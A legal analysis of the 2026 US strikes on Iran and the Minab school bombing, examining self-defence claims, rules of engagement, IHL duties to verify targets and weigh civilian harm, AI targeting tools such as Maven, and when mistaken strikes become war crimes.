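The US government set out its case for the war in two documents. The first was the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), which Ambassador Michael Waltz sent to the Security Council ten days after the war began. Waltz claimed self-defence for the United States and collective self-defence for Israel. Any analysis of imminence, he wrote, had to account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". He cited attacks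 going back to 1979, a growing missile force and failed negotiations, but did not identify a specific attack Iran was about to launch.

On 21 April Reed Rubinstein, the U.S. State Department's legal adviser, made a different argument in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States did not rely on imminence because it had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, when it bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the ceasefire that followed had only paused the fighting. In his view, a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show again that each new use of force is necessary.

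Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, has answered both documents. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, published in Just Security, he argued that Waltz had shown no imminent threat. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center had made the same point in a resignation letter on 17 March. Finucane raises three main objections in his reply to Rubinstein, *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, also in Just Security.

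The first objection is that Rubinstein confuses IHL with the law on when states may use force. Under IHL, an armed conflict can exist after the capture of a single soldier, but that does not determine who had the right to use force. Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict before February 2022, but this did not make Russia's full invasion lawful.

Finucane also disputes the facts. President Trump announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and in October the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended. Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025.

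The third objection is that force was unnecessary, because Omani mediators had said that talks would continue the following week.

Rubinstein has a partial answer to the second objection. A ceasefire doesn't always end a conflict, and both sides reportedly kept preparing for more fighting. Iran had also fired missiles directly at Israel in 2024. Finucane replies that those barrages followed Israeli attacks, but the timing alone would not make them lawful. The law allows a state to prevent the next attack in a continuing campaign, and this argument is probably the best version of the American case.

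A strike in self-defence still needs evidence that another attack was coming. Eight months had passed since the fighting of June 2025, and in the Nicaragua case a delay of several months counted heavily against the United States. Roscini also holds that necessity and proportionality apply for as long as a state uses force in self-defence. If Rubinstein were right, a state could resume a past conflict without any proof of a new threat, which is less evidence than even a broad reading of imminence requires.

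Rubinstein adds that a state facing a nuclear threat may have to act before its enemy has a weapon, because it may not get a later chance. He cites Bethlehem's principles on armed groups for this "last window" argument. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time, which makes it hard to show that the window was closing in February.

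In early March, a UN fact-finding mission said that the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, and Iran's strikes across the region in response, were contrary to the UN Charter (Global News, *Strikes on and by Iran violate UN Charter, independent probe says*, 2026). On the published evidence, the objections to the US case are stronger than the case. Neither American document mentions predictive software, which would add little to an argument that needs no forecast. If the objections are right, the strike on the Minab school was part of an unlawful use of force by the United States, however carefully anyone had checked the target.

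### Hostile intent

American troops deciding whether to fire on an approaching car follow standing rules rather than consulting Article 51. The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020) summarises these rules for military lawyers. A unit may fire in response to a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force against US forces, or to hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and people at any level may judge whether force is imminent from the facts known at the time. Troops should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but the rules don't require it.

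A different rule applies to a "declared hostile force". Once a senior authority has declared a group hostile, units may attack its members because of who they are, without waiting for a threat.

In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn criticises American rules for basing national, unit and individual self-defence on a single idea, with the same definition of hostile intent for all three. The danger is that soldiers with seconds to decide will apply a loose idea of imminence developed for governments with weeks to deliberate.

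Gaston drew on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, lawyers and observers to compare American, British, French and German practice. The European forces mostly based self-defence on their domestic criminal law and read it narrowly. American forces accepted more distant threats as grounds for self-defence. Troops in Afghanistan shot civilians digging irrigation ditches, assuming they were planting bombs, and others who ran away during night raids. In Helmand, US soldiers killed an unarmed man who was carrying a yellow jerry can across a river, because insurgents used such cans to make bombs.

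A narrow rule also has drawbacks. British soldiers told Gaston that it exposed them to attacks they could see coming, and French troops in the Central African Republic had so little authority to fire that armed gangs taunted them. But the broad rule had serious consequences. Gaston cites a US Army research centre's finding that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan occurred in self-defence situations. These cases were also harder to pursue because investigators tended to defer to what a soldier had perceived.

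### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near Barisha in north-western Syria. During the raid, US aircraft attacked a van on a nearby road, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maiming their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says the three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

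Maven's computer vision had detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack, Shabibi reports, drawing on Manson's book about Maven. The military's own account of the next minute comes from a confidential 2020 report that the broadcaster obtained through a lawsuit and described in NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023):

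1. At 11.26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought militants moments before.
2. It turned towards the compound. American soldiers were about 344 metres ahead.
3. It drove 165 metres along the road, and nobody tried to stop it.
4. At 11.27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van.
5. The van kept moving, and the aircraft hit it. When the men fled, US forces fired at them again.

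The military concluded that the men had shown hostile intent by failing to heed the warning. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A suicide bomber and a farm worker would probably both still have been moving after two seconds, so the van's failure to stop was almost no evidence of hostile intent.

The troops had other reasons for suspicion. The van was driving at night towards a raid on one of the world's most wanted men, past the site of a recent firefight, and a vehicle bomb was a real possibility. Before the van appeared, US forces had also fired two volleys near the next village to keep civilians indoors, though Barakat says the three men saw nothing.

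But the troops probably had time for a better warning. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres. If the 344 metres were measured from the junction, the van was then still about 25 seconds from the soldiers. At twice that speed, both times would be half as long. A warning at the junction would have given the driver a real chance to stop, and his response would have been much better evidence of his intent.

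The other evidence for the finding was weak. A pilot reported secondary explosions, which suggested weapons on board, but the investigators could not establish what had exploded. An official later confirmed that nobody had fired from the van. An analyst recommended a classified annex to support the claim that the men were enemy fighters, but Central Command found no record that anyone wrote it. The military did not interview Barakat before dismissing his account, and it has never released the results of a second review.

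Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes further than the evidence. Maven's early models made many errors, but if the report is right, it correctly detected a vehicle here, and people decided what the vehicle was doing and why. Detecting it earlier could have protected the three men, since it gave the troops more time to warn them. The software may have made the van seem more suspicious by singling it out, but it is not publicly known what the commander saw on the screen or whether he knew that a program had found the vehicle.

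### The Kabul strike

A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 resulted from the same kind of mistake, although AI had no reported role and American forces had far more time. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport. A team in Qatar looking for the next attacker followed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as he drove around the city in a white Toyota. Over eight hours, the team made a series of assumptions about what he was doing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. It mistook the water containers he loaded into the car for explosives. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

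General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, at first called the drone attack a "righteous strike", but less than three weeks later called it a "horrible tragedy". The Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He accepted that the team had truly believed it was attacking an imminent threat.

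More time to assess a threat helps only if somebody uses it to look for innocent explanations. At Barisha, troops judged a driver on a few seconds of behaviour. In Kabul, the team had a whole day of evidence, but each new observation seemed to confirm what the team already expected. Ahmadi's stops and the water containers would have looked ordinary to someone who did not already suspect he was a bomber.

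Software could make this kind of error worse or help prevent it. If a program had scored Ahmadi's route by how closely it resembled a bomber's, it would have repeated the team's reasoning while appearing to confirm it independently. Using software to search the video for children, however, might have stopped the strike. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said found signs of a child in the footage, although he had weeks to study it and the team had hours.

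### Why self-defence does not excuse a breach of IHL

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that force proportionate as self-defence must also comply with IHL. Proportionality in self-defence limits the campaign as a whole, while in IHL it applies to each attack. A campaign could therefore be proportionate as self-defence even if one of its attacks, such as a strike on an apartment block, was excessive under IHL.

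Roscini gives the example of a civilian business whose revenue pays for the enemy's war. Destroying it might help stop an invasion, so the law of self-defence could in principle allow the attack, but IHL forbids it because the business is still a civilian object. If a just cause could override that ban, the ban would protect almost nobody, since nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself. Civilians would also lose their protection because of their government's decision, which they may have had no part in.

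Rules of engagement cannot permit attacks that international humanitarian law (IHL) prohibits. They are a state's orders to its own troops, and a state cannot release itself from a treaty by giving an order. IHL has no category of "hostile intent". It protects civilians from attack unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. A French commander described to Gaston a shepherd who talks on his phone as a convoy leaves its base. The commander considered it a clear hostile act if the shepherd was reporting the convoy's position, but would not have ordered troops to fire. If the shepherd was calling his family, he was a civilian protected from deliberate attack, even if his behaviour counted as hostile intent under the soldiers' rules of engagement.

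Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier charged with a crime can plead self-defence if they responded reasonably to an imminent and unlawful use of force. Taking part in a defensive operation is not enough by itself. The plea protects only the soldier on trial, so the state can still be responsible for the breach.

An honest mistake does not automatically break IHL, so the civilian deaths at Barisha do not by themselves prove that the strike was unlawful. But a finding of hostile intent is not enough to show that it was lawful, because the commander also had to do what was feasible to check who was in the van. The military's report leaves about 25 seconds of the van's approach unexplained.

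## What the law on conducting attacks requires before a strike

Before approving the attack on the cold store, the commander in the example had a legal duty to decide whether the building was a military objective and whether too much doubt remained to attack it. The staff had to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, and the commander had to call off the attack if the expected civilian harm was excessive. Additional Protocol I sets out these duties in the most detail. Software can supply evidence for each decision and affect how much time people have to make it.

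The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the Protocol, although 174 states had joined it by 2023. Most of the Protocol's targeting rules still bind all three as customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law.

| Duty | Articles | Does it bind the United States as custom? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | 48 and 52(2) | Yes, though it defines them more broadly than most states |
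| Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | 50(1) | Yes on most views, but it rejects some readings of "doubt" |
| Presume that schools, homes and similar places are civilian in case of doubt | 52(3) | Yes, as the US government told the Senate in 1997 |
| Verify targets and take other feasible precautions | 57 | Yes |
| Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Yes |

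### What counts as a military objective

Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

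An ammunition depot contributes to military action by its nature, and a bridge may do so by its location. The cold store could qualify as a military objective only through its use, or through its purpose if the army planned to use it later. Once the army had moved out for good, the building would be civilian again, even if the database still listed it as a target.

Whether a person may be attacked depends mainly on whether they belong to the enemy's armed forces or are taking a direct part in hostilities. Attacking a driver who is a soldier in the supply corps is lawful in principle, but attacking a civilian driver who delivers vegetables to a barracks is not.

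The United States also treats some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives. An example is an oil facility whose revenue pays for the fighting. Most other states consider this definition too broad. Someone has to choose which kinds of place a target-finding program looks for, so the program will apply one of these definitions to every site it examines.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who honestly mistakes a civilian object for a military one has broken the law. Orenstein, in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (March 2026), describes the duty as objective, meaning that the target must actually be a military objective. The United States accepts a reasonable belief, held in good faith, that it is one. On this view, whether the belief was reasonable depends on how much doubt there was and what the attacker did to resolve it.

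### Whether a score of 0.8 removes doubt

Articles 50 and 52 do not specify how much doubt triggers their presumptions. Read literally, they would prohibit an attack whenever any doubt remained, a standard few attacks in war could meet. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the University of Reading and a scholar at West Point, argues in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the states that drafted the Protocol never intended so strict a standard.

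Armed forces have used several looser formulas. The British manual refers to "substantial doubt", a card for US troops in Iraq required "reasonable certainty", and the United States has required "near certainty" for some counterterrorism strikes. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

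In 2015, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. But a July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may still attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith on that information and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

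Some military lawyers objected to the change. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the presumption burdens American forces and adds nothing, because commanders were already barred from relying on speculation. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War), point out that a footnote in the Manual qualifies the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, considers the changes significant but says they left confusion about how to implement them.

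Suppose a program gives a man a score of 0.8, and tests have shown that 80% of people with this score are fighters. One in five is a civilian, so the score leaves doubt. Whether the law still permits an attack depends partly on what else the attacker could find out. A patrol that sees the man walking towards it with what looks like a rocket launcher has direct evidence and very little time. If he is asleep at home, the army can usually watch the house for another day, so the score is a good reason to investigate him but not to bomb him.

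This approach fits the guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which takes account of the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that an error could cause. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) also rejects a single threshold of certainty. An army that adopted 0.8 as a universal cut-off would ignore the circumstances that both texts treat as essential.

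More controversially, Schmitt argues that attackers may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. He would discount that value for uncertainty about whether the identification is right, whether the attack will succeed, and whether success will have the desired military effect. If the probabilities are 80%, 90% and 70%, the target is worth about half as much as it would be if all three were certain (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504). A commander who looks only at the target's rank could easily overlook this discount.

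But Article 50 does not mention the target's value. A civilian mistaken for a general has done no more to lose protection than one mistaken for a private. Schmitt replies that proportionality already allows more civilian harm for a greater military advantage. Proportionality, though, concerns civilians near a real target, whereas the presumption protects people from becoming targets at all. His approach describes how commanders reason, but it needs a minimum level of certainty that applies whatever the target's value.

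The objection becomes stronger when an army applies one threshold to many people. If it attacks 1,000 people who each have a score of 0.8, it should expect about 200 to be civilians. The estimates of incidental civilian deaths will leave out all 200, because the army has listed them as targets. A commander who sees a single file may reasonably believe that the man in it is a fighter, but the person who sets the threshold knows that this belief will be wrong about 200 times.

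A score shown alone also gives a commander little to assess and can hide doubt. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the quality of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and other possible explanations. The driver, for example, might have a job delivering onions. Software that shows such facts helps a commander resolve doubt.

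### What makes a check feasible

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that "feasible" usually means "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. In his reading, an attacker weighs the civilians a check would save against its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, greater risk to troops or missed targets.

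A state can decline a precaution if the military burden is too high. Few other rules of IHL allow this. For example, a state cannot defend a deliberate attack on civilians by showing that sparing them would have been burdensome. Neither Wolf nor the law provides a formula for deciding when the burden of a precaution is too high.

The benefit of a check depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a check halves the number of false positives. If 20 of every 100 people on a list are civilians, it removes ten civilians per 100 names. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it removes one civilian per 200 names. The check could be compulsory for the first list and optional for the second. Wolf therefore considers measuring the error rate to be the first precaution, since an army that doesn't know the rate cannot tell which further checks it must make.

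A narrow reading of "feasible" covers what a particular unit could do with the people and information it had. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, emphasises that the duties depend on the resources available at the time and on battlefield conditions as a whole. A wider reading includes preparation, so an army can fail in its duty months before a strike. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on potential targets, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

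The wider reading gives a better answer when software sets the pace, because it doesn't let an army reduce its legal duties by buying faster software. An enemy preparing to launch a missile can leave an attacker very little time, but a program that proposes a target every minute doesn't force anyone to attack every minute, because the army can let proposals wait. Speed sometimes has real military value, as when an attacker wants to destroy aircraft before they leave their base, and that value counts against delaying. For each target, the attacker should therefore be able to say what would have been lost by waiting. If the only reason for not waiting was that the next proposal had arrived, the check was feasible.

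The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm teams raise a similar problem. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Analysts cannot consult staff who have been cut, so it would be unfair to judge them as if the team still existed. That reasoning does not apply in the same way to the officials who cut the team, because if "feasible" covered only the resources available on the day, a government could weaken the duty by refusing to fund it.

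AI can also make more checks feasible. Comparing 1,000 fixed sites with recent images by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours. If a program picked out the 50 sites that had changed most, an analyst could examine them in a little over eight hours. An army with such a program would struggle to argue that the comparison was impracticable. Expectations have risen with technology before. Articles of War's *Judging Battlefield Conduct* notes that the Protocol's detailed targeting rules became practicable only once armed forces could aim with reasonable accuracy.

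Verification is only one of the precautions in Article 57. Attackers must also choose weapons, tactics and timing that reduce civilian harm as far as feasible, give effective warning when circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A tool designed only to find people can work against these duties. Wolf observes that attacking people when they reach home, as the army reportedly did with Where's Daddy, seems to maximise harm to others rather than reduce it. The army must consider whether it could attack a person somewhere else, even though home may be where software finds them most easily.

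### Verification in stages

Most discussion of these systems concerns the person who reviews the output. Wolf argues that the duty to verify begins earlier and applies to every decision that can lead to an attack on the wrong target. He divides the process into stages:

1. Legal qualification: deciding which people or objects, or classes of them, are lawful targets.
2. Choosing a method of classification, such as observation by soldiers or software with a human reviewer.
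3. Choosing the features that will distinguish targets from everything else.
4. Classification itself, in which the program proposes a target and a person accepts or rejects it.
5. Identification and location: finding the listed person or object and confirming that it is the right one.

He also distinguishes features that are the facts making a target lawful, such as a person transporting ammunition for an armed group, from proxies, which only tend to occur with those facts. A uniform is usually a reliable proxy for membership of an army. Frequently changing phones is a weak one, though a program can combine many weak proxies into a stronger one.

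The table applies the stages to the cold store and also to the driver, as if the army had considered attacking the driver separately.

| Stage | The driver | The cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Soldiers in the supply corps are lawful targets. Civilian delivery drivers generally are not. | A military supply store is a lawful target while the army uses it or intends to. |
| Method | A phone-scoring program and an analyst, or surveillance by people | An image-comparison program and an analyst, or several nights of drone footage |
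| Features | Calls to soldiers and nights at the store are only proxies. | Lorries at night are a proxy. Visible ammunition would be direct evidence. |
| Classification | An analyst looks for something the program did not use, such as a military pay record. | An analyst asks what else would need a cold store and night deliveries. |
| Identification and location | Does the driver still have the phone, and is the driver there now? | Do the coordinates match the building in the file? |

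The strike in the example failed because it relied on ambiguous features. Lorries arriving at night suggested military supplies, but they were equally consistent with traders moving onions. A final check of the coordinates would not have revealed the error, because the bomb hit the intended building. An analyst could have found it by asking for evidence of what the lorries carried.

Wolf's account also explains why software adds opportunities for error. A soldier who meets someone in enemy uniform has to classify that person but doesn't need to know their name. A team looking for a named commander has already settled the commander's status and only has to identify the right person. If one program lists suspected fighters and another finds them days later, the army has to both classify and identify each person correctly.

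A reviewer can assess the program's own evidence (Wolf calls this a plausibility test) or check something the program has not considered, as reviewers reportedly did when they checked that Lavender's targets were male.

The account shows an investigator which decisions to examine and therefore whom to question. Its weakness is that an army could weigh harms and benefits separately at every stage and accept a small error each time, so someone also has to measure the error rate of the whole process, from the first list to the strike.

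### When civilian harm is excessive

A commander who has correctly identified a military objective may still be prohibited from attacking it. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the commander must estimate both the harm and the advantage before the attack, the number of civilians actually killed does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

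State practice on proportionality varies widely. In *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, Lattimer (2023) judged from a strike in Jabalia that Israel tolerated several times as many civilian casualties as the United States had in its war against Islamic State. This could mean that Israel accepted unlawful harm or that the United States set itself stricter limits than the law requires, and the Protocol contains no ratio that would show which.

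States also disagree about how to assess military advantage. Several count the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, so they can include benefits beyond the destruction of one target. The words "concrete and direct" exclude vague hopes, such as a general weakening of morale. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing proposed weighing the advantage against civilian harm as a "reasonable military commander" would. It accepted that close cases would be open to argument, but expected commanders to agree about many of the clear ones.

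Software can improve the forecast of civilian harm, but a single figure can be misleading. An estimate of four deaths could mean that four people live in a building, or that there is a 10% chance that 40 people are sheltering in the basement. A commander should treat these situations very differently, but can do so only if the program shows the range of possible outcomes. A program that estimates occupancy from active phones might also miss most of the young children.

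A high rank on a target list doesn't show that the harm is acceptable either. The cold store ranked fourth out of 60 possible targets, but the ranking didn't weigh the military value of destroying it against the lives of the people beside it. And because commanders apply the test to each attack separately, faster targeting can increase the total harm without the harm from any single attack seeming excessive. For example, a thousand attacks, each expected to kill two civilians, would kill about 2,000 in total.

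Proportionality also offers little protection once target verification has failed. As Orenstein points out, an officer who believed the Minab school was an unoccupied military building might have expected almost no civilian harm. That false belief would have made the strike look proportionate.

### Whether Minab broke the duty to verify

Lawyers are still debating the strike. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, November 2026) is the first part of an examination of whether the available evidence shows a violation of IHL. Orenstein had addressed the question in March, soon after the first reports that the military had used outdated data.

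Orenstein argues that "feasible" verification requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data. The school was a fixed building, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become civilian. Orenstein therefore finds it hard to reconcile a record years out of date with a duty to do everything feasible. Amnesty International similarly described the apparent reliance on outdated intelligence as a serious violation of the duty to take precautions.

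Later evidence has strengthened the case. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who says in a Sky documentary that analysts routinely warned senior staff about records that no one had reviewed in years. The analyst says the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that its leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. This is one person's allegation, but it is consistent with CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings before the war.

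In Wolf's terms, the military had a sound legal category, since naval facilities can be lawful targets, and the missile hit the intended building. The classification was wrong because it relied on features the building had lost years earlier. Comparing the record with one recent image would have taken an analyst minutes and might have prevented the bombing of a school full of children.

The United States could argue, among other defenses, that analysts sensibly checked missile launchers first. That would explain why nobody checked the school, but not why commanders kept an unchecked and apparently non-urgent target on the first day's list.

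Officers at Central Command could also say that they relied on the agency responsible for the record. This might excuse an individual officer who had no reason to doubt the label, but it is a poor defence for the United States, because the agency and the command belong to the same state and the command was also required to check the target. Orenstein adds that a military lawyer who reviewed the file using the same old label would not have found the mistake.

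A better defence would be evidence that someone had examined recent images and had a sound reason to believe the IRGC was using the building. The government has published no such evidence, and the military's own preliminary finding of outdated data suggests otherwise. Unless such evidence exists, the United States very probably broke its duty to verify the target. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether AI suggested the school or whether anyone committed a crime.

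Orenstein also raised the concern that three missiles hit the school in succession, possibly without anyone reassessing the target between them. Forensic Architecture's later reconstruction weakens this point for the first wave, since all nine strikes landed in about a minute and a half. The duty to suspend an attack matters more for the second wave, when US forces may have had time to learn about the school.

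### Whether fast targeting lowers the standard

Woodcock and Dorsey warn that a fast pace could change what counts as reasonable. Their warning is based on the idea of friction, meaning the pauses in which someone can doubt a file or ask for another check. They fear that if AI removes those pauses, cases like Minab will come to seem normal.

One widely used manual on air warfare bases the legal test on what a reasonable attacker would do "in the same or similar circumstances". If most attackers approve a target after a minute's review, a commander who does the same can cite that common practice to help justify the short review.

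Some military lawyers are already moving in this direction, and not only because of AI. Modirzadeh (2025) describes an effort by lawyers to interpret the law for large-scale wars between powerful states. They accept the law but want to prevent interpretations they think would limit commanders too much, and they prioritize speed and discretion. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 revision of its manual, it stressed that the law does not stop commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance".

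Supporters of flexible standards can reply that the circumstances include the available technology. A standard written in 1977 therefore applies, without amendment, to satellite images and software that its drafters could not have foreseen. A fixed rule would have become outdated. For example, if the Protocol had required attackers to consult a photograph less than a year old, they could now comply while ignoring an image taken that morning.

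Common practice also need not determine what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about barges lost in a storm, the court held the tugboat owners liable because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. By the same logic, an army that can easily compare old and new images should do so even if other armies don't.

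But the tug owners had to answer to a court independent of their industry. Courts seldom rule on individual air strikes, and armed forces usually investigate themselves, using manuals their own lawyers wrote. State practice also helps form customary law, so armed forces have more influence over their own standard than the tug owners had. The worry about lower standards is therefore more serious than the text of the Protocol alone would suggest.

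So far there is evidence of pressure on the standard, but not of an accepted change in it. No court appears to have held that a software-driven pace excuses a missing check, and Lattimer's comparison shows that armies can differ greatly on civilian harm for reasons other than AI. Central Command's reported decision to tighten its procedures after Minab suggests that it did not consider the old ones good enough. But if the Pentagon's investigation concluded that leaving a record unchecked was reasonable because there were so many targets, that would be a clear example of what Woodcock and Dorsey fear.

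The same flexibility makes it hard to judge a strike quickly. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. The tests support this, because outsiders rarely have the attacker's information at first. The UN mission worked for months, and its finding of war crimes still drew criticism. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejected its reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case.

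Investigators can assess compliance with some duties sooner than with others. They need to know what advantage the commander expected to judge proportionality, and that may remain secret for years. Much of the evidence about whether a fixed building was properly verified is public. Within two weeks of the Minab strike, journalists had found the school's website and satellite images of its playground, which showed what a basic check would have revealed, but they needed the military's files to learn whether anyone had made that check.

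## When a mistaken strike is a war crime

The United States could have breached its duty to verify the target in the Minab school strike even if no American committed a war crime. The duty belongs to the state, which can breach it through small failures by many people who meant no harm. A war crime is an offence by an individual, and a prosecutor has to prove what that person knew and intended.

### Why a breach is not automatically a crime

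Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, explains that to call the attack a war crime, a court would have to find that it broke a rule protecting important values, with grave consequences for the victims, and that the accused acted with criminal intent. Failing to take feasible precautions breaks IHL, but it is not automatically a war crime because it is not one of the "grave breaches" that states must prosecute under the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I. The deaths at Minab are plainly grave enough, so the main issue is intent.

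In March 2017, US aircraft struck a mosque in the Syrian village of Al-Jinah, killing 38 people, including five children. A UN commission of inquiry found that US forces had not taken all feasible precautions. It considered the strike unlawful but not criminal, as a Just Security article defending the commission points out.

The US military reached a similar result after its aircraft repeatedly fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people. Its investigators found that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but concluded that these failures were not war crimes because the term typically applies to intentional acts. Kumar describes the discipline that followed as minimal.

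Because of this distinction, investigators can find a strike unlawful, and a state can repair the harm, before anyone has identified a guilty person. But such a finding may have no consequences for anybody.

### Intent and mistake under the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes in Article 8. They include intentionally directing an attack at civilians, civilian objects, or a school that is not a military objective, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The list doesn't include failing to verify a target.

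Article 30 makes intent and knowledge the usual mental element. A person intends an act if they mean to do it. They intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. They must also know the relevant circumstances, such as that a building is a school. ICC judges have interpreted "will happen" as virtual certainty, so on their reading, knowing of a serious risk is not enough.

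Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. An officer who bombs a school believing it is a barracks intends to destroy the building but not to attack a school. An officer who confuses one school with another has no defence, because both are protected. A mistake about the law, such as believing that soldiers' children are lawful targets, is generally no excuse either.

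The belief must be honest, but the Statute doesn't require it to be reasonable. Carelessness still matters as evidence, because judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances and may not believe an officer who claims to have missed something obvious. Some legal systems also treat people as knowing a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. How far Article 30 allows this is unsettled.

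A German case shows how strong the defence can be. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz. The strike killed dozens of civilians who had come to collect fuel. Klein had watched aerial video and relied on an informant who said only insurgents were present. German federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed this. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found the investigation adequate. If a program had labelled everyone at the tankers as a fighter, an officer who believed the label could have raised the same defence.

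### Recklessness in the Yugoslavia tribunal

Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk of a forbidden result. It differs from negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. A reviewer who suspects that a building has become a school and approves the strike anyway is reckless, while one who never thinks of the possibility is at most negligent.

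Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that this covers reckless attacks but not merely negligent ones. Kumar cites other support for including recklessness, such as the ICRC's study of customary law and a 1999 article by the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese. Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town, taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians without wanting to kill them.

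These authorities apply less directly to strikes on mistaken targets. Cassese's gunner knows that the town is full of civilians, and the snipers around Sarajevo could often see the people they shot, but the people who approved the Minab strike may have seen only a naval label. The cases establish that recklessness can be enough for a war crime, but they give little guidance on how strongly someone must suspect that a supposedly military building is civilian.

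The ICC does not have to follow the Yugoslavia tribunal's rulings, and scholars disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime under customary law. In US military law, "willfully" generally means deliberately.

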